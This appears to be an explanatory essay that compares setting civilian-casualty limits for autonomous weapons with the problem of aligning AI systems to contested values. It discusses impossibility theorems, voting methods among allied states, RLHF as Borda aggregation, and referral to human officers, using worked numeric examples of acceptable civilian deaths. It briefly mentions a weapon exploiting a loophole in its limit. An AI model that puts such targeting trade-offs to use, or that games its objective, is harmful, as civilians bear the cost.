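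The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, expects it to become clear over the next two years which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. If states adopt the ICRC's restriction on civilian presence, few autonomous weapons will need a weighting of civilian deaths against military advantage. If states allow these weapons near civilians, the experts will have to consider who may set that weighting and what that person must know about the attack. Until states agree, each army will decide these questions through its own legal reviews and orders.

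## How does this resemble the problem of giving AI systems contested values?

Anyone who builds an AI system has to decide what it should aim for, and an army that sets a limit on civilian deaths faces a version of the same problem. Researchers call this the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people intend and value. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a technical part, getting the system to follow its specification, and a normative part, deciding what to specify.

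A weapon that miscounts civilians or exploits a loophole in its limit has a technical fault. The normative problem would remain even if the software worked perfectly. One officer might accept one civilian death for destroying a tank, while another might accept four. The programmer takes a side by entering any number, and also by entering none, because the weapon will then ignore the deaths.

Benjamin Zeskind, a US military lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025) whose values, judgment and legal interpretation an algorithm would contain, even if programmers could express proportionality in numbers. Much alignment research avoided that question. *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, a 2021 chapter, observed that most technical discussion imagined one person and one AI agent. By that standard, a weapon that does exactly what its commander wants is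 aligned even if the commander wants a massacre. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines alignment better for military systems, requiring them to stay within lawful orders, mission objectives and ethical limits such as avoiding civilian harm. But those aims can conflict, and the definition does not set their relative weights.

### Eckersley's argument against a single utility function

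The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as autonomous weapons and medical decision software, should not have a single, certain utility function. His evidence comes from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of such outcomes can meet every condition on certain short lists, although each condition looks plausible by itself.

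One of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions:

- Quality: there is some population of people with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for the same number of people all to live at one level slightly above that of the badly off.
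- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make the outcome worse.

To see the conflict, suppose a life at welfare level 100 is excellent and lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

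| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| B | 10 people at 101 and 9,990 at 1 |
| C | 10,000 people at 2 |
| D | 10,000 people at 3 |

Dominance addition implies that B is no worse than A. Inequality aversion implies that C is at least as good as B, and egalitarian dominance implies that D is better than C. D must therefore be better than A. But if A is the excellent population required by the quality condition, A is at least as good as D, which is a contradiction. If 9,990 badly-off people are too few for inequality aversion to apply, a larger number will produce the same contradiction.

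If a programmer dropped one of the conditions, the system would act with full confidence on a ranking that most people find wrong somewhere. Eckersley proposes leaving the objective uncertain instead. One method is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Leaving only A and D unranked would not be enough, because the other three comparisons together imply that D is better, so at least two of the four have to stay open. The other method assigns a probability to each of several complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four comparisons, so the chances of breaking them add up to at least 100%, and at least one comparison has at least a 25% chance of being broken. When either method leaves the system uncertain about a choice, it can do nothing or ask a person.

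### Does the argument apply to civilian deaths and military advantage?

Eckersley expects similar results for other competing objectives but does not prove them, and Arrhenius's theorem is about adding lives to a population, so it does not apply directly to air strikes. The simplest demands on a strike, that more military advantage is better and that fewer deaths are better, are also consistent with each other. A weighted sum satisfies both at any positive weighting, so the programmer has to choose among many acceptable rankings, whereas in population ethics no ranking meets all the conditions.

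Stronger demands do conflict. Suppose a commander believes that enough extra advantage can always make up for one more civilian death, but also that an attack killing 1,000 civilians is worse than destroying a radar in an empty desert, however much advantage the attack brings. By the first belief, adding one death to the radar attack, along with enough advantage to make up for it, produces an attack that is at least as good. After 1,000 such steps, an attack that kills 1,000 civilians is at least as good as the attack on the radar, which contradicts the second belief. But the first belief is much easier to give up than any of Arrhenius's conditions, and the ICRC's commentary already rejects it by ruling out extensive incidental losses.

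The impossibility theorems are therefore weak evidence against encoding proportionality. Eckersley's remedy, which lets software hold several weightings, is still useful because nobody can show that one weighting is correct.

Uncertainty about the weighting restrains the weapon only if disagreement between the possible weightings makes it hold fire or ask. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) describes a standard method that multiplies each moral view's score by its probability and adds the results. Suppose the weighting is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5, and the ammunition train in the station has an advantage of 10 and six expected deaths. The train scores 7 at the first weighting and −5 at the second, so it averages 1 and passes. A single weighting of 1.5 would give the same score, so averaging has the same effect as being certain of the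 objective. The weapon attacks even though the target fails under one of the two weightings.

### Three allies with different limits

Suppose three allied countries share a fleet of autonomous weapons. The strict ally accepts at most one civilian death for destroying a tank, the moderate ally four and the lenient ally ten.

The allies could let one authority decide. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) shows that a model can follow a chosen set of values instead of an average. It uses a closest-match method like that of DARPA's triage software. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), recent work lets each stakeholder set its own target. The allies' software could likewise carry three limits and apply the one set by whichever country launches the weapon. Each government would then answer for a limit it had chosen, but the number of civilians at risk beside a tank would depend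 on whose weapon arrived first.

If the lead country sets one limit for everyone, its authority to do so is open to question. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the obstacles to full alignment, since somebody has to choose the values when it is impracticable for everyone to take part. The law does not always identify who has that authority. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an AI system might follow, including where it operates, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects are. In a coalition, these may be different countries, since one ally may have built the weapon and another launched it, while a third supervises it by radio.

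The allies could instead combine their views. The table shows the limit each method of combining them would produce, first if every ally is honest and then if the lenient ally claims to accept 25 deaths.

| Method | Limit | Allies who find it too high | Limit if the lenient ally exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient ally decides | 10 | Strict and moderate | 25 |
| Average | 5 | Strict and moderate | 10 |
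| Majority vote | 4 | Strict | 4 |
| Unanimity | 1 | None | 1 |

The average is the worst of the three collective methods. Two of the three allies consider five deaths excessive, and the lenient ally can get exactly the limit it wanted by exaggerating. A majority vote resists such exaggeration because the moderate ally's figure stays in the middle.

Voting works well here because the allies disagree about a single number, and each presumably prefers limits closer to its own. Ranking whole plans of attack is harder. Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet three conditions together: the group must prefer one option to another if every member does, its choice between two options must not depend on a third, and no single member may dictate the result.

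The allies' average limit also rises from 5 to about 129 if a fourth country joins and accepts 500 deaths per tank. *Position* (2026) argues that AI developers should fix a non-negotiable floor before they accommodate different values, because a fair procedure among people with unacceptable values may endorse those values. Kolt and colleagues propose law as that floor. The proportionality rule would exclude 500 from the vote, but it doesn't clearly exclude four or ten.

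### How training can hide a vote

Developers of language models often combine people's values without openly choosing a method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train software that scores answers by predicted preference, then train the model to produce answers with high scores. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) observes that commercial pressure for consistent products tends to smooth out disagreement between people.

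Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this training resembles Borda voting. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the learned score ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a given answer to another drawn at random.

Suppose five officers compare attacks on the train (advantage 9, six deaths), the fuel depot (6, two deaths) and the radar (2, no deaths). Three use a weighting of 0.5 and rank the train first, then the depot, then the radar. The other two use 1.75 and rank the depot first, then the radar, then the train. A planner then adds a fourth option, the same attack on the train but with a slightly worse approach that lowers its advantage to 8.9.

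| Option | Borda score with three options | Borda score with the near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Train, slightly worse approach | – | 0.40 |
| Depot | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Radar | 0.20 | 0.27 |

With three options, the depot wins even though three of the five officers prefer the train, because all five rank the depot above the radar and two rank the train last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda method favours this kind of broadly acceptable compromise. But adding the near-copy of the train makes the train win, even though no officer has changed their mind and nobody prefers the copy to the original. The researchers worry about paraphrases of the same answer, which language models produce in large numbers. Planning software that generates hundreds of variants of a strike would have the same problem. Removing exact duplicates is easy, but deciding when two plans are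 nearly the same takes another judgment.

None of these votes includes the people who live near the station. Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation only moves the moral choice elsewhere, because somebody still decides who has a say, how to weigh their views and which method to use. A company can consult the users of a chatbot, but an army is very unlikely to ask civilians on the other side how many of them it may kill, so even a fair vote among the allies would count only the attackers' views.

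### Acting only where the allies agree

The allies could also use the referral method described for learned weightings. The weapon would fire without human approval if at most one death was expected, refer the decision to a person if two to ten were expected, and not fire if more than ten were expected.

This gives each ally a veto over what the weapon does autonomously. Baum and Slavkovik show how vetoes can rule out every option, in which case a system needs a fallback such as deferring the decision or asking for human input.

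With referral, the outcome also depends on who answers. An officer from the lenient ally might approve all nine disputed figures, while one from the strict ally might approve none. The allies therefore have to agree beforehand whose officer decides, for example one from the country that launched the weapon. Referral is still the best of the three methods for a shared weapon, because at least a named person who can look at the particular strike makes the disputed decisions.

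### Where the analogy holds

Developers in both fields have to work with incomplete specifications. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers can't write down every behaviour they want from a language model, and that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it. Zeskind makes a similar point about war, where programmers would have to code a commander's intent that can change in a single phone call.

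People in both fields also fix the objective before they know the situation. Van Lier and colleagues write about robots that keep learning after release, so their designers can't know what tasks the robots will face or what they will learn. They add that values change over time. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a limit on a loitering weapon becomes outdated.

van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible and that designers should aim for "acceptable misalignment", in which the remaining risk of harm is limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare this with a playground, where children will sometimes fall but the builder can make sure that they don't fall far or onto hard ground. The law of war has similar elements, since precautions limit the harm, military advantage has to justify what remains, and attackers must cancel a strike that becomes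 disproportionate. But a town accepts the risks of a playground for its own children. In war, the attacker decides that a risk is acceptable and civilians on the other side bear it.

### Where it weakens

Alignment researchers have no agreed text on how a chatbot should weigh honesty against kindness. States do have the proportionality rule, but it leaves commanders a wide margin of judgment. Zeskind quotes the US law of war manual, which describes the balancing as often "difficult and subjective". According to the manual, states left the word "proportionality" out of their treaties because it could suggest that a precise comparison was possible. A programmer therefore needs to find a defensible weighting rather than the single correct one. That is easier, but it doesn't settle the coalition's dispute, because all three limits may be defensible.

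A commander can also be held accountable for the choice. When developers train a model on the pooled preferences of thousands of people, no particular person has chosen the resulting trade-off, and Kolt and colleagues criticise companies for making key alignment decisions with little public scrutiny. With a preset limit, the officer who approved it can be named. Some lawyers still see an "accountability gap" when an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully. McDougall (2019) examines this claim critically in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*. Magdalena Pacholska, a legal scholar, accepts that some military AI complicates individual responsibility but argues that it raises no unique issues for state responsibility. Accountability gives the commander a reason to choose carefully, but the chosen limit may still be wrong.

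The biggest difference is that a weapon can usually hold its fire, while many other AI systems have no neutral default. Baum and Slavkovik give the example of software that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a photograph of a naked child in wartime. Removing it suppresses a historical record, and leaving it up raises concerns about the child's dignity. In medical triage, somebody has to be treated first. Holding fire on a parked tank, by contrast, breaks no rule and often causes only a delay. Zeskind recommends a precautionary principle from the writer Brian Christian, under which designers make systems err on the side of avoiding irreversible or high-impact actions when uncertain.

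That principle gives no clear answer for defensive weapons. Heller notes that armed forces have long used the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships at close range. If it holds fire because a fishing boat might be in the way, the incoming missile may kill the ship's crew, which is also irreversible. For such weapons, the allies would have to agree on a limit in advance, because there is no time to refer the decision to anyone.

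### What each field could borrow

Weapon designers could routinely state how they combine conflicting views. If a coalition publishes its rule, such as "majority vote, after excluding unlawful figures", critics can dispute the rule even if the figures stay secret. Designers could also test any planner trained on officers' preferences by adding near-copies of a strike to its options and checking whether its choice changes.

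Kolt and colleagues want AI developers to use legal methods, such as reasoning from earlier cases or from a rule's purpose, when a specification doesn't cover a situation. Some researchers are already building collections of past decisions to guide AI systems in new situations. This approach is harder to apply to targeting because few past targeting decisions are public.
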